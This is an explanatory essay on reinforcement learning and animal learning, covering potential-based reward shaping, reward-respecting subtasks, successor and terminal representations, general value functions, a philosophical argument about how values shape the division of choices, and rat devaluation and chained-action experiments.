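The theorem is about which policy is best, but an agent may still take a long time to find it. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and using Φ to set the agent's initial estimates. Φ therefore works as a first guess at the value function, which speeds up learning if it is good and slows it down if it is bad.

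The ideal guess is the value function of the best policy. The Bellman equation implies that the reward and bonus then add up to zero on average for the best action and to less than zero for any worse one, so the agent can choose well by looking just one step ahead. But anyone who knows this function has already solved the problem, just like anyone who knows the true values of the two doors in Dietterich's maze.

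Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared several bonuses on a small grid. A line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only the seven-by-seven area around it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third bonus rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance and charged nothing for moving away, much like the bicycle's. Each version had ten runs:

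| Bonus | Success at the end | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Progress bonus with no charge for moving away | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The agents with the progress bonus rarely died, because they spent their time going back and forth. All ten also failed on an easier grid with a wall instead of lava. The straight-line potential used the same distance information, and most agents with it learned the task. But it had no clear advantage over no bonus, because the straight line often leads into the lava instead of to the gap. The shortest-path potential helped agents find the gap and learn faster. The statistical evidence for this advantage was borderline, but it was clearer in a second set of runs with a smaller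 field of view.

The early deaths happened because final states must have a potential of zero, while both potentials were negative before the goal, rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. An agent with the straight-line potential that steps into the lava halfway there gets an immediate bonus of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses for a whole episode add up to 1 whether the agent dies or arrives, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has only begun to learn responds to the 0.5 bonus before it has found the goal. This only wastes some episodes in a simulation, but it could destroy a real robot.

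Khabibullaev and Dandekar also found a failure that they couldn't explain. On the easier grid with a five-by-five view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although all ten runs without a bonus did. One possible cause was a side effect of discounting. They used a γ of 0.99, so an agent that bumps into a wall where the potential is −1 gets a bonus of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 for staying in place. These small bonuses don't change the best policy, but they add up over a long episode, and the learning algorithm also works with shorter stretches. When they raised the potentials so that standing still earned a negative bonus, two runs out of ten still failed. The evidence is limited to a few runs on two small grids with one learning algorithm, but it is enough to show that a bonus can keep an agent from learning the best policy even when it leaves that policy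 unchanged.

### Bonuses from language and vision models

Programmers used to write bonuses by hand, usually based on distances. Researchers now also get them from large pretrained models and from the agent's own experience. The 1999 theorem still holds, but not all of these bonuses have the form that cancels.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps to the potential-based form. A model trained on images and text helps build the potential, and the theorem holds even if the model evaluates the states poorly. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change during training, so it can improve as the agent learns. *S3* (2026) applies the same form to hierarchical agents. The agent's upper level chooses a subgoal every few steps, and the bonus for that level compares the potentials at the start and end of those steps.

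The language models in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* write rewards without this restriction. They may, for example, add a penalty for getting stuck. These rewards come with no guarantee, and a bonus given at every step can encourage longer episodes.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee. It trains language models to carry out long tasks on websites, where an agent may take many steps before it gets any reward. It argues that exact shaping is rarely practical there because nobody knows the true potentials. This argument confuses what the guarantee requires with what makes learning faster. The guarantee holds for any function of the state, however inaccurate, as long as the bonus has the right form. The difficulty on a website is finding a potential that makes learning faster. A rough estimate of progress could be used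 in the formula instead of as a plain bonus, and then it couldn't reward an agent for going in circles.

Curiosity bonuses have the same problem. They reward some agents for reaching unfamiliar states and shrink as those states become familiar. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that such bonuses aren't potential-based and can lead an agent to seek novelty instead of completing its task. The review also describes 2024 work by Forbes and colleagues that converts these bonuses into potential-based form.

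### Counting the reward along the way

A designer can also leave the agent's reward unchanged and use the bonus only to learn an option, as with the subgoal values in the four rooms. The designer still has to decide what besides the bonus should count while the agent heads to the doorway.

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters with a grid of two rooms. The agent starts in one room, and the goal, worth 1, is in the other. A field between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1 for every step in it. A single step there loses as much reward as the goal gives, so the best route goes around the field. With γ at 0.99, this route is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

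A common way to define the subtask is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the doorway. The agent then learns the shortest path, which goes straight through the field. This path is optimal for the subtask but is a very bad way to start the whole journey. Dietterich's maze shows the same problem with recursive optimality, but the loss is larger here, since the robot in the maze wasted only two moves.

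A **reward-respecting subtask** keeps the original rewards and adds a bonus only where the option stops. The agent gets −1 for each step in the field, as in the main task, so it learns to go around it. The bonus doesn't count towards the agent's real total. When the agent later plans with the option, it uses a forecast of the ordinary reward along the way and of where it will end up, so it gains nothing by visiting the doorway repeatedly.

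Sutton, Machado and colleagues gave a planning program accurate forecasts for both options and compared them:

- With the reward-respecting option, the program found the value of the best route much faster than with single moves alone.
- With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with single moves alone.

The program found the best policy in every case because it could always use single moves. The shortest-path option slowed it down, probably because the program had to consider five choices in each state instead of four, and the fifth was rarely useful. The reward-respecting option also added a fifth choice, but it was useful often enough to make up for the extra work.

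The 1999 definition of a subgoal value also counted the reward along the way, although this made no difference in four rooms where every ordinary step had a reward of zero. Much of the later work on finding subgoals dropped that part. The 2022 version restores it and adds a rule for the stopping value, the number the agent receives for stopping in state s:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value in the main task, and x(s) is a feature, a number that describes the state. The weight w is how much the feature currently adds to the estimate, and w̄ is one of the highest values w has had. For the doorway, x is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, w is the doorway's estimated value, and Sutton, Machado and colleagues set w̄ to 1. The agent therefore learns what would be the best way to reach the doorway if being there were worth 1, regardless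 of its current estimate of the doorway's value.

If w̄ were equal to w, the bonus would vanish and the subtask would be roughly the same as the main task. A difference between w̄ and w is useful when a feature's value changes over time. Suppose a doorway leads to a room that has food on some days. On a day without food, the agent has little reason to go there, but it can still practise the route so that it is ready when the food returns. If the doorway always had the same value, the agent could learn that value once and wouldn't need a separate option to plan with.

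Because the stopping value includes v(s), the robot in Dietterich's maze could learn which door was better without a programmer supplying the −2 and the −6. But unlike driving to Red, this subtask depends on the main task, so the best route may have to change when the rewards change.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues also compared several ways of finding options in a grid where moves had random effects. Forecasts for their own options were much more likely to be useful in planning than forecasts for shortest paths to doorways. They also did better than forecasts for options from the option-critic, an earlier method that learns options directly from the main task's reward. Since the option-critic's options also take the reward into account, an option's usefulness depends on where it stops as well as on the reward along the way.

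## A three-step route: what an agent must store when an end changes

A doorway that leads to food on some days and not on others keeps changing in value. How quickly an agent can adjust depends on what it has stored, as a route with three states shows. The agent starts at A, moves to B and then to C, where it gets a reward of 10 and the process ends. With γ at 0.9, as in the chain from work to pleasure, C is worth 10, B is worth 9 and A is worth 8.1 until somebody removes the reward.

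### Cached values and models

Suppose the agent stores only these three values and updates them by temporal-difference learning. After each step, it moves the stored value of the state it was in some or all of the way to a target. The target is the reward it got in that state plus 0.9 times the stored value of the next state.

If the agent moves all the way, nothing changes at A or B on the first walk, because 0.9 × 9 is still 8.1 and 0.9 × 10 is still 9. Only C's value falls to 0. On the second walk B's value falls to 0, and on the third A's does. An agent that expects some randomness will make smaller corrections. If it moves halfway each time, the loss takes longer to reach A:

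| Walks since the change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

If someone instead places the agent at C, so that it sees the reward is gone but never walks from B again, A and B keep their old values indefinitely. Devaluation experiments with rats and people use this effect.

A model-based agent, which remembers the transitions and rewards, replaces the 10 with 0 and calculates a value of 0 for both B and A without taking a step. It can handle a closed door the same way, but it must recalculate after every change, which is slow for a large problem.

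### Storing where a state leads

Peter Dayan proposed a compromise in 1993, the **successor representation**. For each state, the agent stores how much discounted time it expects to spend in every state from then on, under its current policy. From A, it is at A now, at B one step later and at C two steps later, so A's row is [1, 0.9, 0.81]:

| Starting from | Time at A | Time at B | Time at C |
|---|---|---|---|
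| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To value a state, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row by the reward of the state the entry refers to, then adds the products. A is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When the reward of 10 becomes 0, the same sum immediately gives 0. If a reward of 4 appears at B instead, A is worth 3.6.

This works because the agent can separate the rewards from everything else in the Bellman equation. *Reward Bases* shows this by writing the equation out in full, with r for the list of rewards and T for the table of transition probabilities:

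V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

M is the table of discounted times, and it contains no rewards.

The agent doesn't need a model to learn M. A's row is 0.9 times B's row, plus 1 in the entry for A, so the agent can correct each row using the next state's row, just as it corrected cached values. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that M combines model-free learning with quick adjustment to new rewards. For the same reason, Russek and colleagues (2017) argue in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that choices that look model-based may come from simpler computations.

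An agent that uses the successor representation can misvalue a state after a route is blocked. Suppose the reward of 10 is back at C, but the door between B and C is closed, so the process ends at B. An agent placed at B learns this and changes B's row to [0, 1, 0]. A's row still contains 0.81, so the agent values A at 8.1 until it walks from A to B again. This happens because M is itself a cache, which stores expected discounted visits to states instead of values. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment on people that includes both changes in reward (reward revaluation) and changes in route (transition revaluation).

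Another problem is that M describes what the agent will do under its old policy. Suppose the agent could also go from B to a state E, but never does under that policy. If the reward of 10 moves from C to E, A's row in M still has a 0 for E, so the agent values A at 0. Offered a side exit at A worth 1, it would take the exit, even though it could collect the 10 by going to B and then E.

### Storing only the end states

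Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of old habits by making two assumptions. The first is that the agent receives a penalty in every state that isn't an end state. The second is that the agent has a default way of moving, such as choosing at random, and receives a further penalty for departing from it.

These assumptions make the value of the best policy easy to calculate. Let v(s) be that value, let λ (lambda) set the price of departing from the default, and let z(s) be e raised to the power v(s)/λ. Then

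z(s) = e^(r(s)/λ) × average of z(s′) under the default moves

The agent doesn't have to search for the best action in this equation, and z(s) splits into one part for each end state:

z(s) = sum over end states τ of M(s, τ) × e^(r(τ)/λ)

This new M is the **terminal representation**. M(s, τ) is the chance of reaching end state τ from s by default moves, with each path's probability reduced according to the path's costs.

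Let C and E be end states, let the agent turn towards either at B with equal chances by default, and let λ be 1. If A and B each carry a reward of −0.105, each multiplies the entries by e^(−0.105), or about 0.9. B's entries for C and E are then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and A's are 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. With a reward of 10 at C and none at E, z(A) is about 8,921, and A's value is the natural logarithm of that, 9.10. This is 0.90 less than the reward at C, of which 0.21 is for passing through A and B and 0.69 is for choosing C instead of following the default at B. If the reward of 10 moves to E, A is still worth 9.10, and the agent can compute this immediately from the same entries. If the reward disappears, A is worth −0.21, the sum of the rewards at A and B.

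The costs along the way are part of M, however, so a change in one of them makes the stored numbers wrong. Assuming the agent has found out about each change where it happened, it can correct the value of A as follows:

| Change | Cached values | Model | Successor representation | Terminal representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at C disappears | After more walks | By recomputing | At once | At once |
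| Reward moves from C to E | After more walks | By recomputing | After changing its policy and relearning M | At once |
| Passing through B costs more | After more walks | By recomputing | At once | After more walks |
| Door from B to C closes | After more walks | By recomputing | After more walks | After more walks |

The terminal representation is also smaller than a full successor table. For a grid with 100 ordinary states and 4 end states, it has 400 entries instead of 104 × 104 = 10,816. The terminal representation would suit Dietterich's two-room maze, where the best door depended on where the goal was. The robot could learn its routes to the two doors once, then give the doors new values whenever the goal moved. Esterhuysen and Jonsson expect this kind of reuse to be the method's main benefit in hierarchical learning, though they haven't tested it there.

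They mostly compared it with the default representation, an earlier method that also includes costs but stores an entry for every pair of states. In a four-room grid where the goals' rewards changed, the terminal representation did as well as features based on the default representation and better than successor features, an extension of Dayan's method. They also used each representation to give agents a bonus for exploring:

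| Average return, in thousands | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 23 | 276 |
| Successor representation | 98 | 678 |
| Default representation | 2,933 | 3,127 |
| Terminal representation | 2,906 | 2,443 |

Esterhuysen and Jonsson call these results competitive, which is fair for RiverSwim but overstates the result for SixArms. In a test of option discovery, agents that used the whole terminal representation earned the highest average reward. But the original test had no end states, so the experimenters had to add some.

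The method's main limitation is its dependence on end states. Someone has to mark them in advance, and the agent can adjust immediately only to new rewards in those states. Esterhuysen and Jonsson suggest that doorways or other important places could be marked even if nothing ends there, but they leave the details to future work. They also leave to future work larger problems in which an agent can't keep a separate row for every state.

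### Predictions of predictions

The 0.81 in A's row of the successor table is A's ordinary value under an imaginary reward of 1 at C. An agent can forecast any other signal in the same way. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a system of many small learners, called demons. Each demon learns a value function for one question about the world, and its policy and reward can be unrelated to the main task.

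Forecasts like these are called **general value functions**. Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *General Value Function Networks*, define one by a policy, a signal to add up (the **cumulant**) and a discount that can vary with the situation. They give examples from Compass World, a grid with coloured walls in which the agent sees only the colour directly in front of it, which is white in the middle of the grid. To forecast whether it is facing the red wall, the agent uses the policy of always driving forward. The cumulant is 1 when it sees red and 0 otherwise, and the discount is 1 until it reaches a wall and then 0. The value is the probability that the wall ahead is red.

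The cumulant can also be another prediction. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2004) introduced networks in which one prediction is the target of another. In a simple case, the first node predicts a sensor's reading at the next step, and the second node predicts what the first will predict at the next step. The second node therefore forecasts the reading two steps ahead, although the agent never compares this forecast with the reading itself.

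In *Predictions Predicting Predictions*, Schlegel and White describe a two-layer version for Compass World. The first layer predicts which colour the agent would see if it drove straight ahead. The second predicts what the first layer would predict if the agent turned right, so the agent can tell which wall is on its right.

Suppose somebody paints the red wall green. The agent stands one step from this wall, which is on its right, and both layers give red a probability of 1. In each round, the agent turns right and drives forward, then moves each prediction halfway to its target.

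| Round | Second layer: red on the right | First layer: red ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the first round, the turn seems to confirm the second layer's prediction, because the first layer still predicts red. The second layer starts to change only after the agent has seen the green wall and corrected the first layer. B's value lagged behind C's in exactly the same proportions, and a third layer would lag behind the second.

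The agent could have started correcting its prediction about the right-hand wall in the first round by comparing it with the colour it finally saw. But this direct method learns only from complete sequences of actions. Sutton and Tanner compared it with the network in a row of seven states with a sensor that was on at both ends. The learners had to predict the sensor's reading after particular sequences of up to four moves. With 100 steps of experience, the direct learner got 30.8% of its predictions wrong and the network 4.5%. The direct learner had to experience each exact sequence, while the network could build longer predictions from shorter ones.

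Errors can also grow as they pass upward. The second layer in Compass World predicts only one step ahead, but a prediction can also sum another prediction over many steps. With γ at 0.9, a signal that is always 1 sums to 10, a second sum gives 100, and a third gives 1,000. A constant error of 1 in one layer therefore becomes an error of 10 in the next. Schlegel and White also show that higher layers predict further ahead. A single sum gives the most weight to the next step, while a sum of sums gives the most weight to 10 or 11 steps ahead.

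Circular links can also make predictions grow without limit. Schlegel and colleagues prove that the predictions settle on a unique solution if there are no circles, each cumulant is a weighted sum of other predictions, and discounting works in the usual way. They also give an example in which two predictions serve as each other's cumulants. With a discount of 0.95 and both predictions starting at 1, each update multiplies them by 1.95, so they keep growing, to 1.95, 3.80 and then 7.41, although there is no outside signal to predict. Discounting reduced every value to zero in the earlier loop of means with no end, but here each prediction adds the whole of the other to its own discounted future, which more than cancels the discount. Schlegel and colleagues call the absence of circles a necessary condition, but their example shows only that some circles are unstable. If each prediction counted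 1% of the other, the factor would be 0.96 and both would fade to zero.

### Meat or dairy?

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz uses the example of ordering an ice cream to illustrate the usual mapping of reward to basic preference and learned value to instrumental preference. Ordering has a high learned value but little immediate reward, because the eating comes later.

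The mapping holds only for some value functions. A forecast of red walls is a value function, but the agent needn't want to see red. In a two-layer network, the same number is a value in one layer and takes the place of reward in the next. The cached 8.1 at A doesn't quite fit the mapping either once C is empty, because an instrumental preference depends on a belief about what leads to what, and this agent has only the cached number.

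Aronowitz objects that even accurate rewards and learned values leave out part of what people value. An agent can assign values only after it has divided the world into states and actions, and people usually have to make this division themselves. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still counts days from sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up the world.

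The question she asks can change what she eats. Suppose a café serves four dishes, and Masha would enjoy them this much (the numbers are invented):

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Dairy | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 3 | |

If she asks "meat or dairy?" and compares the averages, she chooses dairy, but if she asks "spicy or mild?", she chooses spicy and can expect to enjoy her lunch more. Her enjoyment of each dish is the same in both cases. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option doesn't depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as Miriam's vaccination showed. Aronowitz's argument applies to people who have to stop at a rough division because they can't consider everything, and she accepts that it doesn't apply to ideal agents.

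A defender of the usual mapping could reply that these divisions merely reflect what someone values. Aronowitz tests this reply on robots in hedge mazes. A designer decides what to reward, then gives each robot the simplified description of the maze that best balances the quality of its plans against the computation they require. A robot that trims hedges needs their heights, while one that finds its way out may need only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's job from its description, but the description adds nothing to what the robot values, because the designer derived it from the reward. Aronowitz agrees that for these robots the division is a **mere reflection** of value.

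Aronowitz answers that human divisions have other sources. Psychologists study how people divide a stream of experience into events, for instance by asking them to press a key whenever a new event begins. In a 2018 study by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Keeping every division in line with a person's current values would also take a lot of computation. So Masha's upbringing explains her present divisions, while her rewards neither caused them nor allow us to predict them. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what Masha values.

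The evidence for this is indirect. The study of French and German shows that people's divisions don't all come from their current rewards, but it doesn't show that the divisions contain values, since we can infer little about what French speakers care about from their marking a turn. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiments on whether people's past values survive in their present divisions.

Aronowitz's view changes what counts as a mistake. Hamza cares about birds and knows that visibly coated windows are much safer for them, but he divides the windows in a shop into single- and double-pane ones and ends up with windows that lack the coating. On the usual view, he values birds fully but plans badly. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, because she thinks caring about something partly consists in paying attention to it. He could become consistent by changing how he divides up his choices or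 by caring less about birds. Masha can also resolve her conflict in two ways, one of which is to return to some of her old values.

The cached 8.1 at A weakens the inference from independence to value. The number doesn't follow from current rewards, past rewards explain it, and it affects what the agent does. But it seems more natural to say that the agent hasn't updated the number yet than that it still partly values being at A. Masha's question about lunch may be out of date in the same way.

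Aronowitz's other example, Zaid, is harder to explain this way because he has no earlier value to be out of date. He doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with a brother who does that he starts to divide up his choices as his brother would. Aronowitz thinks this gives him a reason to start caring about birds, although she isn't sure others will find this intuitive. Perhaps his new habit will lead him to care, but then the habit would be a cause of the new value, not yet part of it.

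## Rats and people in two-step tasks

An agent placed at the empty end state of the three-step route learned that the reward was gone, but it kept its old values for the steps leading there. Psychologists put rats in nearly the same position. They teach a rat to work for food, make the food unpleasant in a different setting, and then test whether the rat still works for it.

### Spoiling the food

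Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe an early version that Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly made some of the rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride when they ate the pellets. The other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group began to eat fewer pellets. When both groups got the lever back, the first group also pressed it less, although pressing no longer produced anything for either group.

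Making an outcome less wanted in this way is called **devaluation**, and testing without the outcome is called testing in **extinction**. The test must leave out the pellets because otherwise even a rat that had stored nothing about them could learn from bad experiences during the test not to press the lever.

After the pellets are devalued, a rat with only a cached value for pressing the lever will press as before, at least until it has pressed many times without reward. A rat that remembers that pressing brings pellets can work out that pressing is no longer worthwhile. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less, so they must have stored more than a cached value. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed, and they usually call behaviour that persists after devaluation a habit.

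According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many experiments have found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. The usual account, in which an action starts out goal-directed and slowly becomes a habit, doesn't explain why the rats with two days of training kept pressing after devaluation.

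A rat that keeps pressing may have only a cached value, but it may also not yet know that the food has changed, or the test may be too crude to detect a difference. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* reports that mice responded much less during a ten-minute test simply because no food came, and that this decline dominated the results. A clear drop after devaluation is therefore better evidence about what an animal has stored than no drop.

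### Two actions for one reward

In 1995, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform one action and then another for food pellets. They then let the rats fill up on their ordinary diet, which made the pellets less attractive. The rats performed the second action less often, but they performed the first as often as before.

The 2005 experiments repeated this with illness. Sixteen thirsty rats had a lever to press and a chain to pull. Half had to press before they pulled, and the other half had to do the reverse. After 15 sessions of working for water, they worked for sugar water in one half-hour session. Eight rats got lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, all the rats could press and pull for half an hour, but they got nothing to drink.

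The rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the groups did not differ in how often they performed the first. The rats had learned the order of the actions, since they were most likely to perform the second within two seconds of the first.

None of the simpler ways of storing value predicts this result. If the rats had only cached values, neither action should have become less frequent, because they had performed neither since the illness, whereas with a full model both should have. Temporal-difference learning lowers the values of the last steps first, but only as the agent repeats the route, which the rats had not done.

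Balleine and colleagues suspected that the rats had to taste the sugar again before they could use what had happened to it. In their second experiment, another 16 rats all got the injection immediately. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, half of them got 30 small drinks of sugar water and the rest got 30 drinks of plain water. The test came a day later:

| Since the illness, the rat has tasted | First action | Second action |
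|---|---|---|
| Only water | Stays high | Low |
| Sugar water | Low | Low, but no lower than with water |

They call this effect **incentive learning**, meaning that an animal learns what an outcome is now worth to it by consuming it. It also occurs with hunger. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Some of them then ate until they were full, but they still pressed as often as the hungry rats while pressing produced no food. When it produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, so they had to eat it when full to learn that it was then worth little to them.

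Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. After a food had been paired with illness once, his rats avoided the action that had earned it, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the boxes. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to push a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was only the first of two actions. Rescorla's rats could reach the food directly. When Balleine removed the panel, changes in hunger also affected lever pressing immediately.

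These results don't fit a chain like the one from Miriam's vaccination to freedom from pain, in which the value of a means is a multiple of the value of the next link. The rats' first action stayed strong when the second had weakened, and tasting the sugar weakened the first without weakening the second any further. The first action seems to get its value directly from the sugar.

How often a rat performs an action doesn't directly measure what the action is worth to it, though. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the sight of whatever the rat uses last, just before the sugar, excites it and makes it respond more, and that illness removes this excitement immediately. In their account, the excitement has little effect on the first action, which depends instead on what the rat has learned about the sugar by tasting it. In support, they cite a 2003 experiment by Corbit and Balleine in which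 a separately trained signal for reward increased the second action but not the first. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that the last action is linked to the sugar's most striking features and the earlier one to fainter features, which become unpleasant only when the rat encounters both kinds together. Either explanation fits the two experiments, which had only eight rats in each group.

### When the second action stops working

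Devaluation changes the end and leaves the route alone. Thrailkill and Bouton did the opposite, which is like closing the door between B and C on the three-step route. In *Extinction of chained instrumental behaviors* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2015), hungry rats learned to press a lever when a light came on beside it. After about four presses, that light went out and another came on beside a chain, and about four pulls then earned a food pellet. (Some rats learned the two actions in the opposite order.)

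Over the next four sessions, only the second light came on, 30 times per session, and no food followed. Some rats could pull the chain, others had neither a lever nor a chain, and a control group stayed out of the boxes. When the first light came on again, the rats that had pulled the chain without getting food pressed the lever less than the others.

The control group made this result easier to interpret than those of earlier experiments with cocaine. Those experiments compared rats whose second action had stopped producing a reward with rats whose second action still produced one. It was therefore unclear whether the loss of reward had weakened the first action in one group or continued reward had strengthened it in the other.

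The rats had not seen the first light while the second action was failing, so a cached value for pressing would not have changed much. They must have linked pressing with pulling. Thrailkill and Bouton also conclude that seeing the second light without food isn't enough to reduce pressing, and that the rat has to pull the chain and get no food. This conclusion is less certain, because a rat with no chain to pull has little reason to think that pulling no longer works. Also, rats that had the chain but no lever during those sessions differed from the light-only group only in how quickly their pressing declined during the test.

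In another experiment, 32 rats learned two separate two-step sequences for the same kind of pellet. For half of the rats, the second action of one sequence then stopped producing pellets. These rats performed the first action of that sequence less often, but performed the first action of the other sequence about as often as an untreated group did. A general loss of appetite or general frustration would have affected both first actions.

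Thrailkill and Bouton later spoiled the pellets themselves. *Effects of outcome devaluation on instrumental behaviors in a discriminated heterogeneous chain* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2017) reports that the rats did not perform either action less often, although they went to the food cup less. One interpretation is that the rats treated a means as an end, performing the first action in order to perform the second, so spoiling the pellets made no difference to the first. But each light may instead have triggered its action out of habit. Balleine's rats had no such lights and had worked for sugar water in only one session, which could be why their second action did respond to a change in the reward's value.

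Experiments with pigeons on longer sequences don't show a simple pattern either. In *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* (1995), pigeons learned two three-step sequences, and then the last step of one sequence stopped producing a reward. The pigeons kept up the first step for as long in that sequence as in the other. Bell, McDevitt and Goldenberg (2007), in *The Influence of Intertrial Interval Food on Extinction and Devaluation*, found an effect in one condition, but on the first step and not the middle one. A learner that passed values back one step at a time would have changed its behavior at the middle step first.

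### Means that outlast their ends

When someone plans how to get chocolate from the fridge, the chocolate might have a reward of 10 and the fridge 0, because the fridge is only a means. Everyone agrees that evolution supplied some rewards, such as food for the hungry. Rigoli argues that animals and people can also learn new rewards, and so gain new ends.

His main evidence comes from **conditioned reinforcement**. A rat sees a light before each delivery of food. Later, it gets a lever that turns on the light but brings no food, and it presses the lever repeatedly. This doesn't yet show that the light has become an end, since the rat may be hoping for food.

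In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues therefore put the rats off the food, sugar water, by pairing it with lithium chloride before they introduced the lever. The rats still pressed the lever to see the light. Pressing was a new action, so an old habit can't explain it. Rigoli concludes that the rats wanted the light for its own sake.

In his account, the light first acquires a cached value, much as the states did on the three-step route. This value starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a reward of 10 each time, rising to 5, 7.5 and then 8.75. If the food is then spoiled while the light stays off, the light's value remains 8.75. When the rat later plans what to do, it uses this number as a reward, so it looks for new ways to turn on the light as well as repeating actions that were rewarded before.

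This argument may have a gap. If the rats hadn't tasted the sugar again after falling ill, they could have been seeking the light as a means to sugar they still took to be good. Balleine's rats kept up their first action for that reason. Repeated pairings with illness would rule this out, because a rat that drinks the sugar again after the first illness can discover that it is now disgusting.

Second-order conditioning raises the same issue with a cue one step further from the food. In a 1980 study by Rescorla, animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light, with no food during this second stage. After Rescorla devalued the food, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the animals by then wanted the tone regardless of the food. However, the response was automatic, and he notes that nobody has yet tested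 whether animals will work to hear such a tone after the food is devalued.

Some animals seem more prone to this than others. When a lever appears before food arrives, some rats approach the lever and others go to the food cup. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, the rats that preferred the lever kept approaching it after the food had been made less desirable (devalued), while the others approached the cup less. Other experiments have found that lever-approaching rats do respond to devaluation, perhaps because the experiments differed in where the animals became ill.

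How bad the end has become may also matter. *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) reviews experiments in which a signal for a certain food makes rats or people choose the action that earns that food, even after it has lost its appeal. According to the title, this effect disappeared when the outcome became aversive.

If Rigoli is right about Parkinson's rats, their preference for the light didn't depend on a belief that it would lead to anything good, so they treated the light as an end, not a means, when they chose. But acquired rewards lose their power when an animal meets them often enough without food, which makes the light look more like a means whose value the rat hasn't checked recently. Rigoli suggests that the value might persist in a hidden form and return in a different place, as some extinguished reactions do,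 but he says this is still an open question.

Rigoli thinks that evolution may have favoured acquired rewards because they simplify decisions, which is also the usual argument for caching. But acquired rewards have a drawback even when the food is still good. If the light leads to food worth 10 and the rat adds 8.75 for the light, it counts most of the food's value twice.

Punishment works similarly. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a signal for electric shock. In a 2014 gambling study, people avoided options that came with a signal they had learned to associate with punishment. Animals also choose options that bring a signal that no shock is coming, but researchers have not yet established whether the animals want this signal for itself or only for the safety it predicts.

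The evidence is weaker for the things people are usually said to have turned into ends, such as money. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that money and praise become especially rewarding because they accompany many different rewards. Experiments support this idea modestly at best. Rigoli proposes instead that money is so valuable because it predicts rewards in many settings, but this idea also needs a systematic test.

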